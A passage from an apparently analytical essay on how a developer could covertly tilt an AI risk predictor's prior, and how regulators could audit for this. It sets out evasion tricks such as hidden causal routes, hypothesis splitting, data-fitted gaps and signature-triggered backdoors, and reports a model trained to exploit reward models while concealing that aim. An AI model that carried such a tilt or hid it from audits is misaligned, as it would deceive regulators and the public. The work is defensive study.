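This is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. When b is 0.05, that expression equals 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the chemist can send at most three distinct messages. The cut-offs between the three ranges are 0.133 and 0.467.

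| Chemist's message | Right limit, in tonnes | Limit the regulator sets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 133 | 67 |
| Middle | 133 to 467 | 300 |
| High | 467 to 1,000 | 733 |

A larger bias makes the chemist more tempted to name the next range up. The ranges must then differ more in length to remove that temptation, so fewer fit. With a bias of 100 tonnes, the chemist can send only two messages, and with a bias of 250 tonnes or more, the regulator learns nothing. The low range is the narrowest, so advice that goes against the chemist's interest is also the most precise.

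Versions with fewer messages are always possible too, including one in which the regulator ignores the chemist. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the version with the most messages if they have to choose before the sender learns the facts. Even then, suspicion makes the regulator less accurate. With three messages the regulator's typical error is 126 tonnes, whereas a regulator who simply adopted the chemist's figure would be off by at most 50. Trust would be a good policy for someone who knew that the bias was that small, but the victims of covert steering don't know how large the bias is, or even that it exists.

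### Advisers with a good record

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies a receiver who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend who shares the receiver's aims or an enemy with opposite ones, and who can judge only by the adviser's conduct. An enemy has good reason to give accurate advice while the stakes are low, because this builds credibility, and to mislead the receiver once a decision is important enough to be worth losing that credibility.

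The enemy in this model loses credibility after misleading the receiver, because the receiver discovers what happened. A developer who biased the answer to the release question might not lose credibility, because the harm could take decades to appear and people might then attribute it to bad luck. Even when 1.9% is an honest estimate of the risk, the harm sometimes happens.

A good record is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the regulator initially considers a new predictor 80% likely to be honest, 10% likely to be biased on every subject, and 10% likely to be biased only on questions that nobody can check. The regulator tests it on 200 checkable questions, and it passes every test. An honest predictor would do the same, as would one biased only on uncheckable questions, while one biased on every subject would have a 5% chance of failing each test.

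| Type of predictor | Before | Chance of passing all 200 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 1 | 88.9% |
| Biased on every subject | 10% | 0.000035 | 0.0004% |
| Tilted only on unchecked questions | 10% | 1 | 11.1% |

The tests almost rule out a general bias, which slightly raises the probability of a confined tilt. The odds between an honest predictor and one with a confined tilt stay at 8 to 1, however many tests the regulator adds.

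The regulator now asks about the release. Suppose an honest predictor would be equally likely to answer 0.019 or 0.455, depending on what its chemistry implied, while a tilted one would answer 0.019 regardless. If the answer is 0.455, the predictor must be honest and the regulator can take the figure at face value. If the answer is 0.019, the chance that the predictor is tilted rises from 11.1% to 20%. A tilted predictor's answer contains no information, which would leave the regulator with the average of the two honest answers, 0.237. The risk the regulator should act on is therefore

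0.8 × 0.019 + 0.2 × 0.237 = 0.063

With a limit of 5%, the regulator should refuse the release even though the predictor is probably honest and its answer was below 2%. The release would be acceptable only if the regulator had put the chance of a confined tilt below about 7.7% before asking. These figures depend on the regulator's own guesses about the developer, which the predictor can't supply.

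Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found a similar asymmetry when investors don't know whether an analyst's incentives match their own. Any such doubt prevents the analyst from revealing everything and leads to broad categories like brokerages' ratings. Under certain conditions an analyst with aligned incentives can credibly convey bad news, but never good news, because one who wanted to push up the price would say the same thing. Honest developers of predictors would have this problem too, because users could believe their warnings but would have reason to discount their reassurances.

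### Second opinions

An obvious response is to consult a second expert. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan model a decision maker who hears from two fully informed experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. Even then, the decision maker doesn't learn everything unless the experts can rebut each other.

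Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased experts can reveal everything they know when the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the regulator must choose both how much of the compound the manufacturer may release and where. The manufacturer wants a larger amount but has no stake in the location, while a landowner wants the release moved but doesn't care about the amount. The regulator can ask the landowner about the amount and the manufacturer about the location, and neither has a reason to lie. This works only if both experts know all the relevant facts and the regulator knows what each of them wants.

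People often don't know which experts are biased. Le Quement describes patients who ask one doctor, then a second if they are still unsure, hoping to find one committed to unbiased advice. How much a second predictor helps depends on whether its tilt is independent of the first's. Suppose the regulator consults a second predictor with the same 11.1% chance of a confined tilt, and it also gives 0.019. If the two chances are independent, the honest answer could be 0.455 only if both predictors were tilted, and the regulator's estimate of the risk falls from 0.063 to 0.024, which is low enough for the release to go ahead. If both developers used the same description language or bought the same tilted component, the second answer adds nothing and the estimate stays at 0.063. An answer of 0.019 would be more persuasive than either of these if it came from the predictor of an environmental group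 that wanted the release stopped.

### When the adviser commits to a rule

In cheap talk, the adviser learns the facts first and then chooses what to say. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) considers a sender who chooses a rule for producing information beforehand, tells the receiver the rule and can't depart from it. In their best-known example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor picks an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It implicates 60% of defendants, and exactly half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it implicates. The judge knows how the investigation works and is right to believe its results, but still convicts twice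 as many people as are guilty.

The prosecutor gains so much because the judge's standard is low. Suppose instead that a manufacturer designs a trial of the compound for a regulator who gives accumulation and dilution equal weight and will approve the release only if the risk is at most 5%. To win approval, the trial has to lower the weight on accumulation to about 4.5%. If it always clears a compound that dilutes, it can have at most about a 4.7% chance of clearing one that accumulates. The manufacturer's chance of approval therefore rises only from 50% to 52%.

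A tilted prior is somewhat like such a rule, because the developer fixes it before the regulator asks anything. But in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver knows the rule. A regulator who knew that the predictor had started at odds of 99 to 1, and that the clean records couldn't change those odds, would see that 0.019 reflects only the developer's opinion.

### When the adviser supplies the model

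Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who offers a way of interpreting data that everyone already has, but adds no information. In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who assumes that all five had the same probability of success, and starts with a uniform prior over it, estimates a 57% chance that the sixth will succeed. The persuader proposes that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%.

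The investor accepts the persuader's model because it fits the data better. The five results had a probability of 1.7% under the investor's own model, which was the true one, and 8.3% under the persuader's. Wrong models do especially well when the true process is very random, because a persuader who has already seen the data can always find a pattern in them.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove a limit on this kind of persuasion. If the receiver adopts only models that fit at least as well as their own, then for any state of the world

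new weight ≤ prior weight / probability of the data under the receiver's own model

Data that a model makes unsurprising can't be strong evidence under that model, so a persuader whose model must fit the data well can't move beliefs very far. Suppose the regulator gives the two accounts equal weight and had given clean records a 95% probability. No interpretation that fits those records at least as well could raise the probability of dilution above 0.5/0.95, or 53%, so the regulator's answer to the release question would stay above 0.43. If the regulator had given the records a probability of only 10%, perhaps because they contained a lot of unexplained scatter, the same calculation would impose no limit.

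The receiver's own prior provides protection because the persuader can't change it. In an appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam let the persuader propose the prior as well, and the persuader can then induce any belief the receiver is willing to entertain. Someone who accepts a predictor's answer is in this position, because the predictor chose both the hypotheses and their weights.

Adding rival persuaders doesn't reliably help receivers. Competition favours models that make the past look inevitable, so receivers learn little from the data and tend to stay near their priors. A persuader does better when it can send each receiver a private, tailored message. This suggests that a developer has less scope to steer people with a predictor that uses one prior for everybody than with a system that adapts its assumptions to each customer.

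The theory assumes that people choose a single model by its fit and ignore the persuader's motives, though Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that the main results still hold when they relax both assumptions. Some experimental evidence supports the first assumption. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites studies in which causal stories supplied by others changed people's beliefs, and one in which people who couldn't identify the correct model sometimes chose by fit and sometimes reasoned from the worst case.

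### How far a model can distort correct data

In *Cheating with Models*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2021) ask how large a false correlation an analyst can produce without altering any data. The analyst chooses the variables and the causal links between them, then fits the model properly. The only check is that the fitted model must give the right distribution for each variable by itself. They chose this check because a lay audience could carry it out.

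In their example, a drug company wants to show that a higher dose improves survival over ten years. Nobody can measure that yet, so the company uses a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood. It assumes that the dose affects survival only through the biomarker, and multiplies two correlations that it can measure:

estimated correlation = (dose with biomarker) × (biomarker with survival)

Suppose the dose has no real correlation with survival. Then a biomarker that closely follows the dose can't also closely follow survival, because the squares of those two correlations can't add up to more than 1. The product of the two correlations is largest when each square is 1/2, which gives a false correlation of 0.5.

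Longer chains allow more distortion. For n variables and a true correlation of r, the maximum is

(cos(arccos(r) / (n − 1)))ⁿ⁻¹

When r is zero, this gives 0.5 for three variables, 0.65 for four and 0.73 for five, and it approaches 1 as the chain grows. With enough variables, an analyst can make two quantities that move in opposite directions appear almost perfectly correlated. This result is for linear relations. If every variable has two equally likely values, the maximum for a chain with no true correlation is 0.25 for three variables and about 0.37 for a chain of any length.

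Real datasets give analysts many variables to choose from. In World Health Organization data, Eliaz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between countries' urban populations and deaths from liver cancer. Using coal consumption as an intermediate variable raised the estimate to 0.43 and suggested a plausible story about pollution. In a longer version of the paper, *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), the distortion was modest when the analyst could choose from ten intermediate variables, but close to the maximum with hundreds.

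A stricter audience could find the problem with the coal model by comparing cities and cancer directly. In the drug example, nobody can compare dose and survival directly for ten years. If the dose and the biomarker have a correlation of 0.71, and so do the biomarker and survival, the correlation between dose and survival could be anything from 0 to 1. The company's model gives 0.5 and fits both sets of measurements perfectly. But these measurements can't determine the correlation between dose and survival, so the 0.5 depends on the assumption that the dose works only through the biomarker.

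Hiding a harm is even easier than inventing a benefit. If the industrial compound causes cancer by damaging the kidneys, a developer can make the model estimate the cancer risk through a liver enzyme that the compound doesn't affect. The correlation between the compound and the enzyme is then zero, so the estimated effect on cancer is also zero, however strong the real effect is.

Two of the defences proposed for the Scientist AI wouldn't necessarily catch this. The model that produces the maximum distortion is a chain, the simplest way to connect all the variables, so a prior that favours short theories is unlikely to penalize it. Eliaz and colleagues note that a standard automatic procedure for choosing models would select the same chain, provided the analyst had picked the variables. Automating the inference therefore doesn't remove the bias if someone with an interest in the result chooses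 the inputs.

### Who the sender is when the adviser is an AI

A predictor of the kind LawZero proposes has no preferences about what the regulator does, so the sender in these models is whoever set the predictor's prior. Crawford and Sobel's sender knows the facts, which is why even a biased message conveys some information. But a developer who biases a predictor towards dilution may know no more than the regulator about whether the compound accumulates, and only has to know which answer would be profitable.

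Instructions can give a language model something closer to an adviser's preferences. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the chemist's position, telling each one the true value, its own bias and how its payoff would depend on the receiver's action. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, as the chemist would with a trusting regulator, rather than giving vague ranges. Telling them to be honest or to maximize their payoff made almost no difference. The more advanced reasoning models could often state the correct ranges once they knew how many there should be, but none of the models used them unprompted.

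This exaggeration was harmless because the simulated receiver had a log of earlier messages and the true values behind them, so it could work out the bias and subtract it. The sender would have gained nothing by being vague with such a receiver. For full-scale releases there is no log of true values, so a regulator couldn't estimate the correction.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study an adviser that learns by trial and error which messages lead to the actions it is rewarded for, as a rental platform's software might when it suggests prices to hosts. When its interests differ from the receiver's, it never settles on a stable language. In simulations, it used one message for all values above a threshold and kept inflating its reports of values below the threshold, yet both sides did better than in the best outcome Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. This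 gain depends on the receiver always knowing the adviser's current strategy, which few hosts do. The result also has limited bearing on LawZero's Predictor, because training doesn't reward the Predictor for what people do with its answers.

A regulator who worries about the developer can ask the predictor how probable the clean records are under each account, and how probable severe harm would be. The regulator can then apply its own weights instead of relying on the predictor's final figure. But the developer could also have biased the 0.9 figure for accumulation, since no release at that scale has tested it. And if the developer left accumulation out altogether, the regulator would have to think of it before asking about it.

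## Testing a predictor for a tilted prior

Most tests of a forecasting system compare its predictions with what happened. A regulator might measure log loss on records held back from training, or check calibration, that is, whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. Neither check can distinguish a predictor that answers the release question with 0.019 from one that answers 0.455, because both fit the records of small releases equally well and the full-scale release has no outcome yet.

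Calibration checks could eventually expose a tilt. Suppose a developer tilts the predictor's answers to 20 unrelated release questions from 0.455 to 0.019, the true chance of severe harm is 0.455 each time, and all 20 releases go ahead. About nine of them do severe harm. If an auditor pools these answers with 1,000 sound answers of 0.019, the pool contains about 28 harmful events, while the predictions imply about 19. That gap is only about two standard deviations, and the auditor can observe it only after about nine releases have done severe harm.

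An auditor can run other tests before the outcomes are known. What these tests can detect depends on whether the auditor sees only the predictor's answers, also sees the hypotheses and weights behind them, or has the developer's network and training records as well.

### Asking questions

An auditor who can only send questions can check whether the answers cohere. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer, and the overall risk should equal the weighted average of the risks under each account:

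P(harm) = P(accumulation) × P(harm | accumulation) + P(dilution) × P(harm | dilution)

This check catches a developer who changed only the final answer. If the predictor gives 0.019 for harm but elsewhere puts accumulation at 50%, the right-hand side is 0.455. Describing the compound by its chemical structure would also catch a backdoor that responds to the product's name. But a prior tilted to put accumulation at 1% passes, because 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 is 0.019. Training in LawZero's design would help it pass, because Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor by removing inconsistencies among its probabilities, which would bring every related answer into line with the tilt.

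Questions about related compounds are more promising. If the predictor gives each of 20 chemical relatives a 50% chance of accumulating and this compound 1%, its predictions can be consistent with the laws of probability, but the developer has an exception to explain. The developer could avoid that by tilting the predictions for the whole family, but then somebody can test the relatives. If ten accumulate and ten don't, a predictor that gave each an independent 1% chance has a total log loss about 32 nats higher than one that gave each 50%. Unless the compound has no close relatives, the developer therefore has to choose between a conspicuous exception and a tilt broad enough to test.

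The auditor can also ask for the risk with and without the clean records. The predictor with odds of 1:99 gives 0.019 both times, which would refute a sales brochure's claim that the figure came from the records. An honest predictor with even weights doesn't change its answer either, so the test shows only that the records made no difference.

An auditor can learn more by asking about hypothetical evidence. Suppose the developer hid the tilt in the link between accumulation and the speed of breakdown in shallow soil, and the predictor answered 0.019 after soil tests showed quick breakdown. If the auditor asks what the answer would have been had the tests shown slow breakdown, the predictor gives 0.891. A chemist can then judge whether a soil test should change the answer that much.

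An auditor can add evidence to a question more easily than take it away, because a trained network has already learned from its data. Taking evidence away strictly requires a second copy of the network trained without it. Asking a language model to disregard the evidence is a poor substitute, since Slocum and colleagues found that models mostly kept an implanted belief even after being warned that their training had included something false.

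The most direct test is to ask which explanations the predictor considers and how much weight it gives each one. In LawZero's design, an answer can come with the statements that the Explainer used. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalize a rationale that merely looks plausible, because it would be inconsistent with the Predictor's other probabilities. A toxicologist reading the list could notice that accumulation was missing. The auditor should ask for accumulation's total weight, because a thousand versions at 0.05% each look negligible individually but add up to 50%. If the total is 1%, the regulator knows what produced the 0.019, but still has to decide whether 1% is reasonable. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which no list would include.

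Comparing a predictor with others built independently helps to show where priors matter. Suppose five systems agree closely about sick animals, but their answers to the release question range from 0.02 to 0.6. The disagreement suggests that the data don't settle the release question, and the developer of the system that answered 0.02 should explain why its answer is so low. That answer may still be right, perhaps because the developer hired the best chemist. Even if all five systems answered 0.02, their priors could still be tilted, because the developers might share a description language.

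### Recomputing the answer with other priors

An auditor who can see the hypotheses and their weights can recalculate the prediction with different weights. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger describes the subject as "the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The auditor chooses a class of priors and reports the lowest and highest answers it produces. Leamer's extreme bounds do much the same for regressions.

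Sivaganesan and Berger study a widely used class called ε-contamination. It contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q

where π₀ is the original prior, ε is the share of its weight in doubt, and q is any prior from a permitted set. Suppose π₀ gives accumulation 1%, ε is 10%, and q can divide its weight between the two accounts in any way. Accumulation keeps 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9%, and gains between nothing and 10%. Its weight therefore runs from 0.9% to 10.9%, and the answer to the release question from 0.018 to 0.107.

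The reported 0.019 is close to the bottom of that range, and the top is more than twice the company's 5% limit. The same exercise barely changes the forecast in the animal trial, because the data there far outweigh the prior. Even for a predictor that started at 99 to 1 for "harmless", the forecast for the next animal stays between 0.2999 and 0.3000 however 10% of the prior weight is moved.

Somebody has to choose ε, which *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* describes as the assessed amount of error in the original prior. With ε at 3%, the highest answer is 0.045 and the release passes, but at 4% it is 0.054 and the release fails. The width of the range also doesn't distinguish a tilted prior from an honest one. If the original weights are even, the answer runs from 0.41 to 0.50, a range as wide as before.

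The permitted set for q matters too. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, gives an exact formula for the highest posterior weight that a group of hypotheses can reach:

highest weight = ((1 − ε)Zw + εL) / ((1 − ε)Z + εL)

Here w is the group's posterior weight under the original prior, Z is the probability the original mixture gives the data, and L is the highest probability any hypothesis in the group gives the data. On the release question L equals Z, so the formula reduces to (1 − ε)w + ε, which is the 10.9% above. Suppose q may also include an unlisted hypothesis. This hypothesis makes harm certain and happens to match the scatter in the records so well that L is 100 times Z. With ε at 10%, it can reach a weight of 92%, and the answer rises to 0.92. Sivaganesan and Berger exclude some of the stranger priors by requiring q to have a single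 peak.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, offer a method that needs no ε. They split the prior into a part that data can revise (in Gustafson's notation, the prior for φ) and a part that data can't (the prior for λ given φ, where λ is whether the compound accumulates). They keep a single prior for φ and allow every possible prior for λ given φ. For the release question, this produces the full range from 0.01 to 0.90. It also exposes the tilt hidden in the soil link, because the tilt is in the part of the prior that the method varies.

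The method can measure how much apparent precision comes from the prior. In the HIV survey, allowing every prior for the missing people gives the full range from 6.6% to 11.2%. With unlimited data, analysts who assumed that fewer than a fifth of those people were infected would report an interval only a fifth as wide, entirely because of that assumption. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend publishing both kinds of result. When they reanalysed a standard economic model of monetary policy, every 90% robust interval they reported included zero, so the model couldn't establish even the direction of the effects without relying on the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have revealed the same problem in other applications.

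A range from 0.01 to 0.90 is honest, but the company can't decide what to do from it alone. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) favours minimizing regret for policymakers in this position, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one. Count severe harm as a loss of 1, and suppose that the benefits of the release just justify a 5% risk. If the company releases and the compound accumulates, its regret is 0.90 − 0.05, or 0.85. If it holds back and the compound would have diluted, its regret is 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04. Under this rule, the company should hold back because it risks less regret that way. But the rule would also block many harmless actions for which somebody can describe a frightening hypothesis that fits the records, so the list of admissible hypotheses still has to be justified.

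*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) proposes a check that takes less computation. The auditor raises the prior to a power close to 1 and rescales it to add up to one, then separately does the same to the likelihood. Powers above 1 strengthen the prior and powers below 1 weaken it. Raising the likelihood to a power resembles having more or fewer observations. If the answer changes with the prior but not with the likelihood, the data are contributing little to it.

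| Analysis of the release question | Original weights 1:99 | Original weights even |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the prior | 0.019 | 0.455 |
| 10% of prior weight moved freely | 0.018 to 0.107 | 0.41 to 0.50 |
| Every prior on the two accounts | 0.01 to 0.90 | 0.01 to 0.90 |
| Prior raised to powers from 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.013 to 0.032 | 0.455 |

The check misses the prior's influence in the last row. Raising equal weights to a power leaves them equal, so the answer stays at 0.455, although it depends completely on the prior. A developer could exploit this by splitting the dilution account into 99 versions and giving each 1%, the same as accumulation. All 100 weights are then equal, and the answer of 0.019 no longer responds to power-scaling the prior. The 2021 paper warns that finding no sensitivity to power-scaling doesn't rule out sensitivity to other changes. An alert auditor would still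 notice that the answer doesn't respond to the likelihood either, which is odd for a conclusion supposedly based on evidence.

### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved that for most Bayesian models of continuous measurements, arbitrarily small changes to the model can produce any answer within the range that the quantity could take. The assumption behind robust analysis, that small changes to a model have limited effects, can therefore fail completely. The result holds for any amount of data, provided the measurements are precise enough. They measured the size of a change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, point out that two models a billionth apart on this scale are practically impossible to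 tell apart by testing.

In one of their examples, a model estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single reading of 0.5. The original model contains many distributions, some concentrated near 0 and others near 1, and its estimate is about 0.5. The altered model differs only in a tiny gap around 0.5, where all the distributions except those concentrated most extremely near 1 are a billion times less likely to produce a reading. The reading falls in the gap and practically eliminates the distributions made less likely, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Narrowing the gap brings the two models as close as anyone likes, as long as the instrument is precise enough to place the reading inside it.

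Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, reply that nobody would use such a model, because nobody would know where to put the gap before seeing the data. In their version, the true value is 0.30 and four readings give an estimate of 0.26. Cutting gaps at those four readings can push the estimate to about 0.99, although the readings would have a probability of around 10⁻³⁸ if that were the true value. They conclude that the class of models is too large and includes many that no statistician would accept. The statistician Michael Evans makes a similar argument in a review. He says wide ranges are uninformative when the class of priors is too large, because a class that includes a prior concentrated on the most extreme value will always produce that value. He adds that real measurements have finite precision, and he distrusts paradoxes that disappear once everything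 is finite.

Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. To the complaint that their priors depend on the data, they reply that every robust analysis looks for the worst prior given the data, so the same complaint would apply to all of them. They also tried excluding models under which the data were very improbable. In one example, the highest possible answer before any data was 0.5. If each reading's probability could differ from a reference value by up to 1% in either direction, their formula gives a highest possible answer of 0.88 after 100 readings and 0.98 after 200. The range of answers stays the same only if every model gives the data exactly the same probability, in which case nothing can be learned from the data.

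Sprungk proves that small changes in a prior cause proportionately small changes in the posterior, which seems to contradict the result of Owhadi and colleagues. But the two results measure the size of a change differently. Sprungk holds the observed data fixed and measures how much the likelihoods change on average across hypotheses, so a gap at the observed reading counts as a large change. Owhadi and colleagues average over all the data that might have appeared, so a narrow gap counts as a very small change. Sprungk's measure seems more useful for an auditor who has the records, though his bound becomes looser as the data become more informative.

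The release question involves no brittleness, because both accounts give the records equal probability, so the range of priors carries over unchanged to the posteriors. But a developer could use an extreme method based on the theorems to make the data count against accumulation. Having already seen the company's records, the developer publishes even weights, then rewrites the accumulation account so that it gives almost no probability to the exact concentrations in them. The predictor's answer drops to 0.01, and its total log loss rises by only 0.7 nats. Wallstrom and Higdon, who reply that no statistician would accept such a model, assume that somebody reads it. An auditor could expose the trick by asking how probable slightly different readings would have been, or by rerunning the predictor on a fresh set of measurements alone. The fresh measurements would fall outside the gaps in the rewritten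 account, and the predictor would return 0.455.

### Searching the network and its training

Auditors with access to the network itself can run a different kind of audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. The model was trained on synthetic documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It came to exploit those flaws, including ones it had never been trained to exploit, and further training taught it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send queries didn't. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when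 a further step pooled the findings of many runs.

Investigators in these audits were looking for an aim that connects a model's answers, which a tilted predictor needn't have. Marks's model treated many unrelated requests as chances to score well with a reward model, and this left a pattern for them to find. A predictor trained towards odds of 1:99 has no such aim, so anyone who searched its internal activity for an aim of helping the company would correctly find nothing.

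Searching the training data should transfer better, since it could reveal thousands of synthetic articles about dilution or a filter that removed every article about groundwater. Auditors can also measure how much each record affects the answer. Naveiro and colleagues note that their method for choosing which records an attacker should delete can also be used to test how robust a decision is. An auditor who applied it to the release question would find that deleting any number of clean records changes nothing.

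Some planted behaviour is practically impossible to find, even with full access to the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) shows how a developer can add a backdoor to any model so that it misbehaves only on inputs carrying a valid digital signature. A computer can easily check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one, so an auditor who can only send queries has practically no chance of finding the backdoor. For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also build backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The developer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

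*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels on poisoned training examples can't achieve this. If training can teach a model to recognize a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. Kaneko tested four language models with one trigger that was easy to learn and another based on a problem that cryptographers consider hard. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together on the easy trigger, and both stayed at chance on the hard one. The result doesn't help a defender who has no examples or doesn't know that a backdoor exists. It still suggests that an outsider who can only plant text is less able to hide a backdoor than a developer who controls the weights.

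Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The defender works out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs, which the backdoor is unlikely to have affected. The release question has no such pattern, because answers about small releases don't determine what happens at full scale. But a regulator can remove a tilt without finding it by replacing the developer's weights with the regulator's own and retraining.

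Cryptographic hiding matters less for covert steering than for an ordinary backdoor. A backdoor stays hidden because the auditor can't produce the input that triggers it. In covert steering, the regulator already knows which question matters and can see the answer of 0.019, so the developer only has to hide why the answer is so low. Cryptographic hiding matters more if the predictor answers 0.455 during the audit and 0.019 when the company's own software adds a signature to the question. A regulator could guard against that by sending the deciding question personally.

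### Evidence of intent

The tests that work on the release question all show that the answer depends on the prior. A 1:99 prior fails them in the same way whether an honest chemist or a dishonest developer chose it, and a prior with even weights fails them too. To show that somebody meant to steer the answer, an auditor needs evidence about how that person chose the prior.

The obvious place to look is the training logs, which might record that the developer tried four description languages, asked the release question after each run, and kept the language with the lowest answer. Timing can also be evidence, for example if accumulation's weight fell from 20% to 1% in the week after the company signed a contract. Other evidence can include an exception to the developer's usual method or a different number used in private. If a company buys insurance priced for a 10% chance of groundwater contamination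 while its predictor puts accumulation at 1%, it presumably doesn't believe the predictor.

A pattern across many questions can also be evidence of a tilted prior. Suppose an auditor chooses 20 unrelated questions that the data don't settle and in which the developer's clients have a financial interest, then compares the predictor's answers with the median of several independent systems. If the differences from the median had nothing to do with the clients, about half the answers should fall on the side that favors them. Eighteen or more would do so by chance only about once in 5,000 audits. A predictor that is optimistic about industrial chemicals for unrelated reasons might also reach 18 if every client made chemicals, so the auditor should include clients that profit from alarm about chemicals, such as a company that sells water filters.

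This approach can't help with a developer who tilts a single question and keeps no logs. Interviewing the person who set the prior may not help either, if the company considered twenty chemists and picked one who sincerely believes in dilution. In that case, the auditor would learn more by interviewing the nineteen chemists the company rejected.

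## Committing in public to priors and hypotheses

If the company had been required to say in advance how it would choose a chemist, an auditor would have less need to track down the nineteen it rejected. Scientists already make this kind of commitment through pre-registration, in which they put a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis in a public archive before they collect or look at the data. If they then try several analyses and report the one whose result they like best, readers can compare the paper with the plan.

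Some forms of public commitment are stricter than others. Binney and colleagues (2025) list three: uploading a plan to a repository, publishing it as a peer-reviewed protocol, and submitting it as a Registered Report. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are, so the researchers gain little by hunting for an exciting result.

### How well it works in science

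Medicine has the longest experience with registering studies in advance. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 a committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition for considering a trial for publication. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that had checked 6,314 studies, nearly all medical, against their plans. It estimated that in 29% to 37% of studies the main outcome in the paper differed in some way from the planned one. In one case the planned outcome was sharpness of vision after six months, but the paper reported how many people had become short-sighted over three years. Many of the articles didn't record whether researchers had disclosed such changes, so the estimate includes open changes as well as hidden ones.

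*Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* sampled 100 preregistered meta-analyses and found that all of them departed from their plans. The median number of departures was nine, and the median number of undisclosed departures was eight. The plans were also vague, covering a median of 13 of the 23 decisions examined. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published brain-wave studies fully followed their registrations. Peter Clayson, who led that analysis, thinks the cause is busy researchers neglecting to report small changes, rather than fraud.

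The evidence that preregistration reduces bias is mixed. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers. Among those that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of preregistered papers and 57% of the others. But 69% of those preregistered papers had registered no hypothesis or a different one. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones and didn't find fewer positive results in the preregistered studies.

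Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in economics. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the signs of selective analysis, but those signs were significantly weaker when a study also had a complete analysis plan. This difference may arise because careful researchers are more likely to write complete plans. Even so, registering a study without specifying the analysis seems to do little to prevent selective analysis.

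A public plan can be useful even when researchers break it. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a paper whose abstract called the study preregistered, even though the plan didn't include the published analysis. Outsiders could spot the mismatch because both documents were public.

### Priors in drug trials

Drug regulators have applied the same idea to priors. In January 2026, the US drug regulator announced draft guidance on trials whose main conclusions depend on Bayesian analysis, and asked for comments by 13 March (FDA, 2026). *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still called it a draft in June. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, and even a final version would only make recommendations.

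FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) says that fixing the prior in advance is "always critical". A company should set its criteria for including earlier studies before it searches for them, consider evidence both for and against the drug, and list every source it excluded, with the reason. It should also estimate how many patients' worth of information the prior contains. Under a rule like this, a company that consulted twenty chemists and used only one chemist's opinion would have to list the other nineteen and explain why it excluded them, or lie about them.

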